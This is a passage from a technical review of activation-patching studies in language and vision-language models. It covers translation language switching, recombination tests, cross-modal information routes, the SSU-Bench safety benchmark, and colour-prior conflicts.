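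These controls separate item-specific information from general information, but an item's finished answer is also item-specific. The two versions of a reading question have the same correct option, so the matched donor may have supplied an understanding of the passage or merely the letter "B". Between layers 16 and 17, the share of patched runs that repeated the donor's choice rose from 0.30 to 0.80, which fits either account. Reordering the recipient's options would help tell them apart, because the patched run should choose the answer's new letter if the state carries the answer's content, but the old letter if it carries only the letter.

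*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) has the same limit. Ruscio and Thompson copied last-position states between two phrasings of a factual question, one that the model answered correctly and one that it did not. States from the correctly answered phrasing gave the right answer support that states from questions about other facts did not. But their main residual-stream copy was made three quarters of the way through the model, and both phrasings have the same answer, so the copied state may carry the fact or only the first token of its answer.

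### Other target languages and other models

When the donor translated into a language other than English, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer outputs. For recipients translating into Khmer, a Chinese donor changed the language of at most 44% of outputs and a Hindi donor at most 42%. Between Ukrainian and Russian, the figure was 8%. Qian and Scherrer interpret the three stages as an English default, then content, then the final choice of language.

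The model appears to distinguish related languages despite their low rates. At layers 24 and 25, a small number of sparse-autoencoder features captured over 90% of the average difference between the last-token states for the two languages. The recipient's prompt names its target language just before the last token and shows five examples of translations into it. Later layers can read both again after the patch, which may be why copying a single state rarely changes the language.

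The order was the same in two more models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the switch to English came at layer 18, content at layer 19 and the resolution of related languages at layer 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers were 13, 14 and 24. The first two stages overlapped slightly in Llama, where the matched donor was already 0.74 points ahead of the shuffled one at layer 13, a statistically significant difference but small beside the total effect of 46.6 points at that layer. In both models, the matched donor brought reading accuracy to at least 98% at the final layer, but this result is guaranteed there because the researchers had chosen questions that the donor run answered correctly. With unrelated donors, accuracy stayed at 23% to 25%.

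### Predicting an answer that neither run would give

A more demanding test combines part of the donor with part of the recipient, so that the predicted output differs from both runs' own answers. Copying a finished answer would then produce the predicted output only by coincidence. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used donors that translate one word from German to Italian and recipients that translate another word from French to Chinese. If the donor's word is "book" and the recipient's is "lemon", the four possible outputs are the Italian and Chinese words for "book" and "lemon".

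In Llama 2 7B, when the last-token state was copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it answered "limone", the Italian for lemon, which neither run would have produced alone. From layer 17 on, it answered "libro", the donor's answer. The middle result shows that a copied state can carry the output language without the word, which fits the early, content-independent switch to English in Gemma. This order, with language before word, may depend on the task, as Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite.

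The experiment by Variengien and Winsor described earlier, in which the model answers the donor's question from the recipient's story, is also a recombination test. Every question must have an answer in every story, and different questions about one story must have different answers, so that the output shows which question the model answered. Variengien and Winsor built 15 datasets that meet these conditions. They also used patching to correct the model on inputs where planted text distracted it from its question. Copying in the state from a single input that a person had checked restored the question and raised the accuracy of Pythia-12b from 15.5% to 97.5%.

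*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) applies such a test to a property that the prompt never states, the language of a passage. Each prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. The model must give the letter for the passage's language. Suppose the recipient's table reads Finnish W, Japanese K, Swedish V and Turkish Z, and its passage is in Japanese, so the answer is K. The donor's passage is in Swedish, and its table assigns Swedish a letter other than V. If the copied state carries the language, the model should answer V, the letter for Swedish in the recipient's table.

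Mazaheri scored the model's choice among the recipient's four letters by the rate of the predicted letter minus the average rate of the two unrelated ones:

$$\Delta = P(\text{predicted}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{other}_1) + P(\text{other}_2)\right]$$

If a patch destroys the computation and the model picks a letter at random, both terms are 0.25 and $\Delta$ is 0. The unpatched run almost never gives the predicted letter, so comparing against it would wrongly count that 0.25 as a success. Mazaheri reports that this mistake produced six false positives in one early run. The table gives results for 150 recipients, with ranges over three random assignments of donors.

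| Layer of the copy | $\Delta$ | Share still giving the recipient's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | about 0 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 36 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.81 |
| 39 | 0.30–0.40 | 0.55 |
| 42 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 0.23–0.34 | 0.45 |
| 48–57 | 0.14–0.32 | 0.17–0.21 |

Copies up to layer 33 have no effect on the answer. In a separate measurement, Mazaheri found no trace of the donor's language in later layers after a copy at layer 33, about half the full effect after a copy at layer 36, and the full effect from layer 39 onward. The layers above an early copy can still attend to the recipient's passage, so they may recompute its language. Mazaheri favours this explanation but did not test it by hiding the passage.

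These results come from copying the states of the last twelve tokens. When Mazaheri copied only the last token, the change in the choice of letter was indistinguishable from zero, although the scores moved towards the predicted letter. Copying four positions gave a $\Delta$ of 0.13, and copying twelve gave 0.34. The language information that decides the answer is therefore spread over the end of the prompt, and a sweep of the last token alone would have missed most of it. The dog/cat experiments did not require copying a span of tokens.

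### Why the deepest layers fail the test

Copying the state at the last layer always reproduces the donor's output, so any recombination test must fail there, even though an ordinary transfer curve ends at 1. The recombination curve falls back at the depth where the model has finished combining the property with the rest of the input and the state holds the result.

Mazaheri treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable. In deeper layers, accuracy on the recipient's question falls sharply, and Mazaheri concludes that the patch replaces the whole late computation instead of supplying a language. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because a patch that worked every time would also reduce accuracy to 0. It is more informative to look at how often the model picks the two letters that are neither the recipient's own answer nor the predicted one. Since the four shares add up to 1, the average share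 of these two letters is $(1 - a - \Delta)/3$, where $a$ is the share still giving the recipient's own answer. The average is 2% to 5% at layer 39, where nearly every changed answer was the predicted one. At layers 48 to 57 it is about 16% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from a random choice.

The predicted letter can also be the donor's own answer by coincidence. The paper states that this letter never appears in the donor's prompt, but its appendix reports that it matched the donor's answer in 8 of 60 pairs. With those pairs excluded, the model chose the predicted letter about as often at layer 39 (44%, up from 43%) and layer 48 (unchanged at 48%). At layer 57 the rate fell from 37% to 29%, only slightly above chance. So the copied states still seem to carry some usable information about the language at layer 48, but by layer 57 they carry little besides the donor's answer.

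The results for the study's second model, Gemma-4-31B, are harder to interpret. At layer 37 of 62, $\Delta$ was 0.11 to 0.17, with accuracy of about 0.75. In deeper layers, $\Delta$ rose to between 0.55 and 0.65 while accuracy fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. Mazaheri calls this the study's largest signal of wholesale copying. By the same arithmetic, however, the model chose the predicted letter in roughly 70% of these cases and each unrelated letter in about 10%, as successful recombination would produce. Copying would have produced the donor's own letter, which should usually differ from the predicted one. Reporting how often the patched model gave the donor's own answer would distinguish between these readings.

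A recombination test can also fail at every layer tried. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) studies spatial reasoning in multimodal models, using problems where the model must compute an intermediate value and then apply a second step to it. In one example, the recipient's intermediate value is 2 and its second step adds 3, while the donor's intermediate value is 12 and its final answer is 11. Copying the donor's intermediate value should make the recipient answer 12 + 3 = 15. None of the 384 patched runs gave the predicted combined answer, and only one gave the donor's intermediate value. This does not show that the models lack an intermediate value, because each patch replaced the state of only one token. The value may be spread over several tokens, as the language was in Mazaheri's experiment, or later layers may recompute it from the recipient's input.

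## Where does a decision about an image reach the last token?

Information about an image can reach the last token directly from the visual tokens or through the text tokens that follow them. The last-token curve alone doesn't show which route the information took, so researchers also patch the visual and text tokens, or block attention between them.

### Two routes from the image

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout on four LLaVA models, with questions such as whether a door is to the left or right of a bed. The question tokens took in general information about the whole image in the lower layers, then information about the objects in the question in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the result passed from the question tokens to the last token. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong,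 Awais and colleagues (2026) found the same order in models that process video and sound, and found no direct route from either to the last token. When the input contained several separate images and sound clips with text between them, the information travelled along parallel routes instead.

Knockout shows which connections a model can answer without, but not which ones it normally uses. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) therefore relied mainly on patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. In their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, they used pairs of images that lead to different answers to the same question. In one test, they copied the states of the question tokens from the donor run at every layer but didn't patch the visual tokens, so the question tokens supported one answer and the visual tokens the other. The table gives the share of answers that matched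 the question tokens.

| Task | Synthetic shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 0% | 90% |

Patches at single layers gave the same result. For spatial relations, patching the visual tokens stopped having an effect in the middle layers, and patching the text had an effect instead. For object names, patching the text had no effect at any layer, so information about the object must have reached the last token directly from the visual tokens. When the prompt listed the possible answers, more of this information went through the text.

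When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, the models switched to the text route and still did the task. A knockout experiment on object naming could therefore suggest that the direct route is unimportant, even though the intact model uses it. In text-only models, backup components usually make up for only part of the damage, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

### Pairs that are unsafe only in combination

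Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced safety verdicts that depend on both the image and the text. In their benchmark, SSU-Bench, the model must answer "Yes" if a request is safe with the image and "No" if it is not. Two annotators checked that each image and each request is harmless by itself.

The benchmark has 57 text pairs, each differing in one word, and 60 image pairs, each differing in one region of the picture. In one text pair, the user asks whether the object in the picture can put out a "wood" fire or a "petrol" fire. In one image pair, the user wants to light the candles on a birthday cake, and the unsafe picture shows an oxygen tank next to the table.

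The text pairs depend on the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged 43, 39 and 28 of them correctly with the picture, but only 23, 16 and 10 without it. Replacing the picture with a written caption restored almost the full score. The image pairs less clearly meet the requirement that the picture be harmless alone. With an empty request, Gemma-3 called 23 of the 60 unsafe pictures unsafe, compared with 5 and 4 for the other two models. Leaving out the pairs that failed this check or a similar one moved the midpoint by at most one layer.

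Each image pair also has a perception question, such as "Is there an oxygen tank next to the table?" The models answered it correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both pictures correctly in only 15 to 28. Models called an unsafe picture safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those they answered the perception question about that picture correctly. So most of these failures occur after the model has detected the hazard.

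### Three stages

For the pairs that a model judged correctly, the researchers copied states from the run on the safe input into the run on the unsafe one. They patched the changed word or image region, the text after it, and the last token. The ranges cover the three models.

| State copied | Transfer, text pairs | Transfer, image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word, highest value | 0.99–1.02 | |
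| Changed image region, mean before the midpoint layer | | 0.34–0.57 |
| All visual tokens, mean before the midpoint layer | | 0.79–0.90 |
| Text after the change, highest value | 0.52–0.79 | 0.59–0.94 |

Mean transfer at the last token was 0.01 to 0.03 over the layers before the midpoint and 0.91 to 0.96 from the midpoint on.

In the early layers, the changed word or image region carries the information. For text pairs this must be true at first, because the word is the only difference between the inputs. The image result is more informative, because the vision encoder can spread an edit over the whole picture before the language model receives it. The changed region accounts for much of the transfer, although it makes up only 4% to 6% of the visual tokens. Patching the same number of random visual tokens gives a transfer of at most 0.02. The edit still spreads considerably, and in InternVL3-8B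 the visual tokens outside the region gave a higher mean transfer (0.42) than the region itself (0.34).

In the middle layers, the decision depends mainly on the states of the text after the change, which includes the rest of the request and the chat markers before the answer. In an image pair, this text is the same in both inputs, so its states can differ only because of information from the image.

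The last stage is the jump at the last token, which had its midpoint at layers 45 of 64, 19 of 28 and 26 of 48 in the three models for text pairs, and at layers 44, 18 and 26 for image pairs. So a changed word and a changed picture reach the last token at almost the same layer in each model. Last-token patching therefore works for at least some decisions about images, although some studies of other tasks have claimed that it fails in vision-language models.

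The averages of 0.01 to 0.03 before the midpoint and 0.91 to 0.96 after it make the jump look more remarkable than it is. Transfer has to start at 0 and end at 1, so any steep curve would have a low average before its midpoint and a high one after it. The agreement between individual pairs is better evidence that the jump is real. Transfer crossed one half within one layer of the midpoint in 153 of 160 pairs, and within two layers in 156.

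The jump also comes after the model has gathered most of the information it needs. The researchers tested this on MSSBench, an existing benchmark that shows the same request with a safe and an unsafe picture. Copying the last token alone restored the safe verdict from layers 44, 18 and 25 in the three models. Copying all the text after the image, including the last token, restored it from layers 31, 12 and 20. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the text held enough information to determine the verdict about 13 layers before the last token alone did.

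### Checks with other methods

The researchers repeated the analysis with other interventions, questions and data. Where two values appear, the first is for text pairs and the second for image pairs.

| Analysis | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token patching, midpoint | 45 / 44 | 19 / 18 | 26 / 26 |
| Same, with the perception question | – / 44 | – / 20 | – / 26 |
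| Same, on 46 text pairs written later | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| Steering, first layer above one half | 45 / 45 | 19 / 18 | 26 / 26 |
| Steering with a direction from the other kind of pair | 45 / 44 | 19 / 19 | 25 / 26 |
| Knockout, window with the largest effect | 40–47 / 40–47 | 17–20 / 18–21 | 22–27 / 22–27 |
| Probe, first layer above 0.9 | 42 / 40 | 18 / 18 | 22 / 20 |

The midpoint layer is not specific to safety, since the answer to the perception question goes through the same three stages and reaches the last token at almost the same depth. Salazar and colleagues found a direct route for object naming. The routes may differ because the SSU-Bench questions already include the object's name, so the model only has to decide whether the object is there.

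For the knockout test, the researchers blocked attention in windows of four to eight layers and measured how much of the gap in logit difference between safe and unsafe inputs remained. When they stopped the last token from attending to the image, at least 92% of the gap remained, even with the block at every layer. When they stopped the text after the image from attending to the image, 24% to 56% remained. When they stopped the last token from attending to that text, 32% to 73% remained. The 73% is from Gemma-3, where much of the information evidently reaches the last token outside the six-layer window or by another route.

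The patching results make a direct route from the image to the last token unlikely in the intact model. If the last token normally got its information directly from the image, copying only the text after the image would not give a transfer of up to 0.94. The 92% figure alone would not rule out a direct route, given the fallback routes that Salazar and colleagues observed.

The second step, from the text to the last token, runs through relatively few attention heads. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used half of the text pairs to select the 20 most important heads. Blocking these heads removed 33% to 59% of the gap on the other half, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2% to 9%. Of the top 20 heads for text pairs, 12 to 16 were also among the top 20 for image pairs.

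Steering tests whether changing the verdict requires the full state of the matched donor. The researchers averaged the difference between safe and unsafe last-token states over all the other pairs, then added this average to the unsafe input's state. This worked at the same layers as copying the pair's own safe state. An average from image pairs also changed the verdicts of text pairs, and vice versa. Random directions of the same length closed at most 5% of the gap. Changing the verdict at these layers therefore doesn't require the details of a particular scene.

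This average could represent "safe" or just the answer word "Yes". To find out which, the researchers reversed the instruction, so that "Yes" meant unsafe. At the midpoint layer, adding the original direction still pushed the model towards the safe answer, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. Two to four layers later, it pushed the model towards "Yes" instead. So the last token carries a judgement first and an answer word later, the same order that Thavarasa and Sukumar found for true and false conditions. The researchers could not run this test on InternVL3, because it judged only eight pairs correctly under the reversed instruction.

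The direction also seems necessary. Removing it in the five layers around the midpoint, at every position from the changed word or the image onward, left at most 28% of the gap, whereas removing the direction that the output layer uses to separate "Yes" from "No" left at least 98%. The direction affected ordinary answers as well. Without any safety instruction, 42% to 53% of the models' replies to the image-pair requests warned of a risk. Pushing the states towards unsafe raised this to between 60% and 82%.

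The direction for the perception question differs from the safety direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.40 in Qwen2.5-VL, −0.46 in InternVL3 and −0.03 in Gemma-3, whereas the safety directions from text and image pairs had a similarity of 0.92. The negative values may occur because the safe picture gets a "Yes" to the safety question and a "No" to the perception question.

The probe predicted the model's verdict from the last-token state. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random input the model called safe above a random input the model called unsafe, so guessing would score 0.5. The score passed 0.9 up to six layers before the midpoint, so some information about the verdict is readable at the last token before there is enough there to determine the answer. The probe also reproduced the models' errors. At the last layer, it predicted the correct label about as well as the models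 did, so there is no sign that the last token holds a more accurate verdict than the model's answer.

The noise test was the weakest check. It changed the verdict in only 28 of 66 image pairs and typically moved the logit difference less than half as much as the edited picture did. The successful runs gave midpoint layers of 45, 19 and 24.

### Where models lose hazards they have seen

In 59 image pairs, a model called both pictures safe although it answered the perception question about the unsafe one correctly. To find where the model loses information about these hazards, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared these pairs with the ones it judged correctly. At each position, they averaged the difference between unsafe and safe states across the correct pairs and used the result as a direction. They then measured how far each pair's own difference extended along that direction, on a scale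 where 1 is the average of the correct pairs. The correct pairs score below 1 because the researchers left each one out of the average used to score it.

| Position and question | Correctly judged pairs | Hazards seen but missed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed image region, safety question | 0.55–0.62 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Text after the image, safety question | 0.89–0.92 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Text after the image, perception question | 0.93–0.94 | 0.75–0.85 |

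The table is useful because it shows where a missed hazard loses its effect; a low value somewhere is expected. The hazard is as strong as usual in the visual tokens, but very little of it reaches the text after the image when the question is about safety, whereas most of it does when the question is about perception. At the last token, missed hazards moved the state only 13% to 24% as far towards unsafe as hazards in the correct pairs did.

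Attention patterns point to the same step. In the layers where the text tokens draw information from the image, they attended less to the changed region in the missed pairs than in the correct ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, the region's share of this attention was about half its share of the visual tokens in the missed pairs, and equal to it in the correct pairs. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, attention to that region was also lower in the safe pictures of the missed pairs. Where the text tokens attend therefore seems to depend on the scene and the request, not on whether a hazard is present.

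The researchers then strengthened this step. For each visual token, they estimated how far it would push the text after the image towards unsafe if the attention heads read only that token. In all layers up to about the midpoint, they multiplied the text's attention weights on the top 10% of these tokens by 32. This recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards. Boosting random visual tokens recovered about 14, and lowering the threshold for calling a picture unsafe recovered 18.

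The same boost in the layers above recovered only 1 of the 59, as the three stages predict. By then, the verdict has already passed from the text tokens to the last token, so more information about the hazard can reach the text tokens without affecting the answer.

The difference could also arise because the later boost covered only 9 to 21 layers, while the earlier one covered 19 to 46. But in a separate test, the researchers boosted attention to the changed region by a factor of 16 in just the four to eight layers where the text normally takes in information from the image. This recovered 19 hazards, so the position of the boosted layers seems to matter more than their number.

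The boost also made the models call 15 safe pictures unsafe, out of 142 that they had judged correctly without it. On MSSBench, with the same settings, it raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 370 to 614 out of 1,800 across the three models, but it also raised the number of safe pictures called unsafe from 70 to 127.

### An extra answer that changes the choice

The second study keeps the picture the same and changes only the list of answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, asked nine vision-language models where one object is relative to another. A model might choose correctly between "left" and "right" but switch to "behind" when the list also includes that word. The researchers attribute this to spatial lexical bias, the language model's tendency to favor certain spatial words.

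The pictures were synthetic scenes with two objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube. To rule out a preference for a particular answer letter, the researchers tested every order of the options and counted a picture as correct only if the model was right in all of them. They defined a case as a fixed combination of model, set of pictures, true relation, wrong alternative and added word, and kept only extreme cases, where accuracy was 100% with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points with three. This left 55 cases in seven models.

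The drop in accuracy depended on the added word's meaning. In these cases, accuracy fell by an average of 97.8 points with a spatial word but by 16.7 points with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern". When the models answered wrongly with the spatial word on the list, they chose that word 97.7% of the time. Mean accuracy was still only 16.3% when the list held just the true relation and the added word, so the number of options did not cause the drop.

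This last result raises a doubt about the two-option success, because a model that can tell left from right may not encode that the object is to the left rather than behind. Ma and colleagues argue that it does, partly on the basis of a probe. They trained the probe on last-token states from prompts that the model had answered correctly, and tested it on 7,443 prompts where the model had chosen the added word. At the best layer of each model, the probe identified the true relation with an average accuracy of 99.8%. Accuracy was 13.7% with a blank picture, and close to the 25% expected from guessing with shuffled training labels.

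The probe already exceeded 92% at the first layer, where the last token has attended to the image only once. The probe may be detecting where the objects appear in the frame there, rather than a relation the model has computed. As the researchers acknowledge, the probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

They also found that the last token attends to the same parts of the picture whether there are two options or three. This is weak evidence too, because attention can rise without affecting accuracy. In one of the audio-visual models that Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied, attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but accuracy stayed at 42.24% when the last token was blocked from attending to the video from that layer on.

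Retraining gives stronger support. Ma and colleagues trained a small add-on to the language model on pictures of one other pair of objects, leaving the vision encoder and projector unchanged. Three-option accuracy on the selected cases rose from 2.2% to 91.7%. The visual tokens must have contained enough information for the correct answer, though the original language model may never have extracted it.

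### Exchanging the two prompts

To find where the added word takes effect, the researchers swapped last-token states between two-option prompts that the model answered correctly and matching three-option prompts that it got wrong. They call it a rescue when the state from the correct run fixes the three-option answer, and corruption when the state from the wrong run spoils the two-option answer. Both prompts contain the same picture, so the experiment traces the effect of the option list but cannot show where information about the picture reaches the last token.

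On average, rescue first made every answer correct at about 60% of the model's depth. Corruption first lowered accuracy below 100% at about 64%. The researchers call the transition "sharply symmetric", but the rescue figure marks the end of a rise, like a saturation layer, while the corruption figure marks the start of a fall, like an onset layer. Rescue must have begun before 60% and corruption must have finished after 64%, so measuring both at onset or both at saturation would give a gap at least as large as the reported four points, which is about one layer in a 24-layer model.

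One explanation for the gap is that the model decides on a relation before it decides on a letter. Suppose the two-option prompt lists A for left and B for right, while the three-option prompt lists A for left, B for behind and C for right. In a rescue, the copied state leads to the correct answer whether it carries "left" or "A". In a corruption, a state that carries "behind" matches no option in the two-option recipient, so the later layers may still produce the answer for "left". The answer changes only once the state carries the letter B. Corruption would then start later than rescue, at the depth where the state switches from carrying the relation to carrying the letter. Nobody has tested this, but one test would be to move the correct option to a different letter in the recipient. Rescue should still work at the layers where the state carries the relation, and fail where it carries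 the letter.

Differences in confidence could have the same effect, because a more confident answer should take a larger change to overturn. With two options, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.83. With three, the correct answer still had 0.30, so the wrong one had at most 0.70.

The gap also fits the earlier case where either the copied state or what later layers still read from the recipient is enough to produce the correct answer. In a two-option prompt, those layers read a list without the distracting word, which could keep the answer correct for a layer or two after the copy.

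### From the added word to the last token

Ma and colleagues followed the added word's influence more closely in the 24-layer InternVL2-1B. This time, the donor prompt also had three options, with an irrelevant word in place of the spatial one, so the two lists had the same length and order. They compared the logit difference between the true answer and the added one across the two prompts, and measured how much of the gap each copy closed.

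Copying the state at the added option's own token worked up to layer 12, while copying the last token's state worked only from layer 14. In the experiment on matching names across scripts, too, one position stopped having an effect just as the next one started.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the two effects are steps of the same process. They copied the correct state into the added option's token at layer 12, which closed 82% of the gap. When they also reset the last token at layer 14 to its state from the failing run, 63.8% of that improvement disappeared. Most of the influence therefore passes through the last token's state at layer 14. The remaining third or so must reach the answer after that layer, either from the option's token or through other positions.

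These results come from a single case with 30 prompts. Layer 14 is also about 60% of the way through the model, but the researchers warn against comparing it with the rescue figure, which comes from two-option donors and counts correct answers.

Setting parts of the state at the added option's token to zero is a cruder intervention, but it gives some idea of how general the first step is. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 of the state's 896 values at layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to above 80%. From layer 13 on, even zeroing the whole state did not help. All seven models had such a limit, at depths ranging from 26% to 67% of the way through the network. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the limit was at layer 8 of 32, and the average rescue becomes complete only at a much later layer. In that model, the added option's influence may remain at other positions for many layers before it reaches the last token.

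### What the selection of cases leaves out

The 55 cases that met the criteria are about 8% of the 648 combinations. Each model and set of pictures has 24 combinations (four true relations times three wrong alternatives times two remaining words), and there are nine models and three sets. The cases are spread unevenly across models, as 16 came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, three from Qwen3-VL-8B and two from Qwen2-VL-2B.

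The selection used no information about layers, so it does not directly favour a particular depth. But it keeps only cases in which the model almost always answers with the added word, and these are likely to give unusually clean curves. Where a model answers with the added word half the time, the word's influence might reach the last token at a different layer in each prompt, or compete with the correct answer until the final layer.

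Ma and colleagues also tried looser criteria, requiring at least 90% accuracy with two options and a drop of at least 50 points. This raised the number of cases from 2 to 13 in one Qwen model and from 3 to 6 in the other. The depth limit for zeroing the added option's state did not change. They repeated only the zeroing test, not the exchange of last-token states, so the 60% and 64% figures apply only to the extreme cases.

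SSU-Bench has a milder form of the same problem, since its midpoint layers come only from correctly judged pairs. Missed hazards have no midpoint layer because the model gives both inputs the same verdict. In these cases, the information hardly reaches the text after the image.

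## Why do studies of conflicts between image and prior knowledge disagree about last-token patching?

Two studies showed vision-language models familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Both took their pictures from the Visual-Counterfact dataset, but they reached opposite conclusions about last-token patching. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged and concludes that the method fails in vision-language models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find where models settle on either the colour in the picture or the colour learned in training.

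### Different pictures, one layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked the same question in both runs, "What color is the banana?", but changed the picture. The donor run's image showed a yellow banana, and the recipient run's image showed a blue one. A successful patch changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow".

They patched only one layer in each model. To choose it, they applied the logit lens to the last token and looked for the first layer where the visible colour stably outscored the remembered one. This crossover came, on average, between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. They name the patched layer for only three models, which are LLaVA-v1.5-7B (layer 12 of 32), InternVL2-8B (19 of 32) and Qwen2-VL-7B (18 of 28).

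The researchers patched 100 examples in each of nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a flip when the output changed from the visible colour to the remembered one. Copying the last token flipped 0% to 1% of answers. The paper refers to an appendix for the details, but that appendix covers only patches of the full sequence. The table shows flips per 100 examples for the other patches, with models ordered by crossover depth.

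| Model | Mean crossover (% of depth) | All positions | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro-7B | 36 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60 | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
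| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 82 | 57 | 0 |

The paper's main evidence that last-token patching fails is the contrast between 0–1% for the last token and 60–84% for all positions. But the full-sequence result is guaranteed, because once every position holds the donor's state, the later layers receive nothing from the recipient and must produce the donor's next-token scores. This is true at any layer, even in an untrained network. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* calls patching all positions of the residual stream uninformative for this reason.

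The guarantee also explains two findings that the authors interpret as facts about the models. None of the 900 patched examples flipped from the remembered colour to the visible one, because the donor was always given the ordinary picture and nothing in that picture favoured "blue". The authors instead infer that the layer mediates the decision in one direction only. They also suggest that some examples may not have flipped because of redundancy across layers, but no redundant copy can survive a patch that replaces every position. Some of these examples did not flip because the recipient had already given the remembered colour. When the recipient had named the visible colour, 79% to 94% of examples flipped.

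The results for visual tokens alone are more informative, because the recipient's text tokens might already have contained the answer. In most models, the text tokens evidently contained little of it at the patched layer.

### Different questions, every layer

Lietzow and colleagues kept the recoloured picture and changed the question, asking "What color is this strawberry here?" in one run and "What color is a strawberry usually?" in the other. They copied the last-token state between the runs at every layer, in both directions, in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They measured transfer by logit difference and counted how often the model's top answer changed.

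They kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467, depending on the model. Wrong answers to the second question caused most of the exclusions. The models answered it correctly for 92% to 96% of ordinary pictures, but for 18% to 56% of recoloured ones.

The next table gives the first layer at which the copy changed half of the answers.

| Model | Layers | "Here" state copied into "usually" run | "Usually" state copied into "here" run |
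|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

The authors conclude that visual answers are the default and that answers from memory require extra computation in later layers. Unequal confidence in the two answers could explain some of the gap between the directions. But transfer measured by logit difference also rose earlier in the "here" to "usually" direction, so counting flips does not fully explain the gap.

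They then patched individual attention heads at the last token and found that 2.5% to 4.8% of them had a marked effect. Zeroing the outputs of the heads that promoted the donor's answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers from memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the visual answers. This asymmetry depends partly on how they selected the heads. When they selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, zeroing their outputs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 40.6% of visual answers and 1.4% of answers from memory. They note that 40.6% is still well below 68%, but the reversal shows that some visual answers also depend on a small set of heads.

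### Did the single-layer patch come too early?

The studies probably disagree because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the last token before the colour had reached it. The main sweep by Lietzow and colleagues can't test this, because both of their runs used the same picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying the last-token state at layer 12 changed half of the answers to the "usually" question. That state may have carried only the instruction to report the visible colour, and later layers could then have read the colour from the recipient's own picture. When the pictures differ, copying the same kind of state leaves the answer unchanged.

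An appendix to their paper reports a better test, which kept the question fixed and swapped the ordinary and recoloured pictures, as in the other study. Transfer at the last token again rose in the second half of all five models. The smallest range of layers containing 80% of the rise began at 52% to 76% of the network's depth, depending on the model. The fixed ends of the curve guarantee that such a range exists, but they don't determine where it lies.

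Both studies include LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has 32 layers. A rise that begins at 52% of the depth or later would start at about layer 17 or later in this model, but the crossover used to choose the patched layer averaged 12.7.

The evidence for Qwen2-VL-7B comes from a different task. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The donor run used different colours and a question about the other side. Copying the last token's activation from the donor run into the recipient run had no effect through layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, it changed the answer to the colour in the recipient's picture at the position that the donor question referred to. From layer 23 on, the answer was the donor's colour.

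The patch at layer 18 in the banana experiment is therefore in the range where Cui and colleagues found no effect. Patching at layers 20 to 22 would probably have had no effect either, because the banana is in the same place in both pictures, and a state that carries only a position would still direct the model to the recipient's colour. If colour appears at the same layers in both tasks, the patch was about five layers too early.

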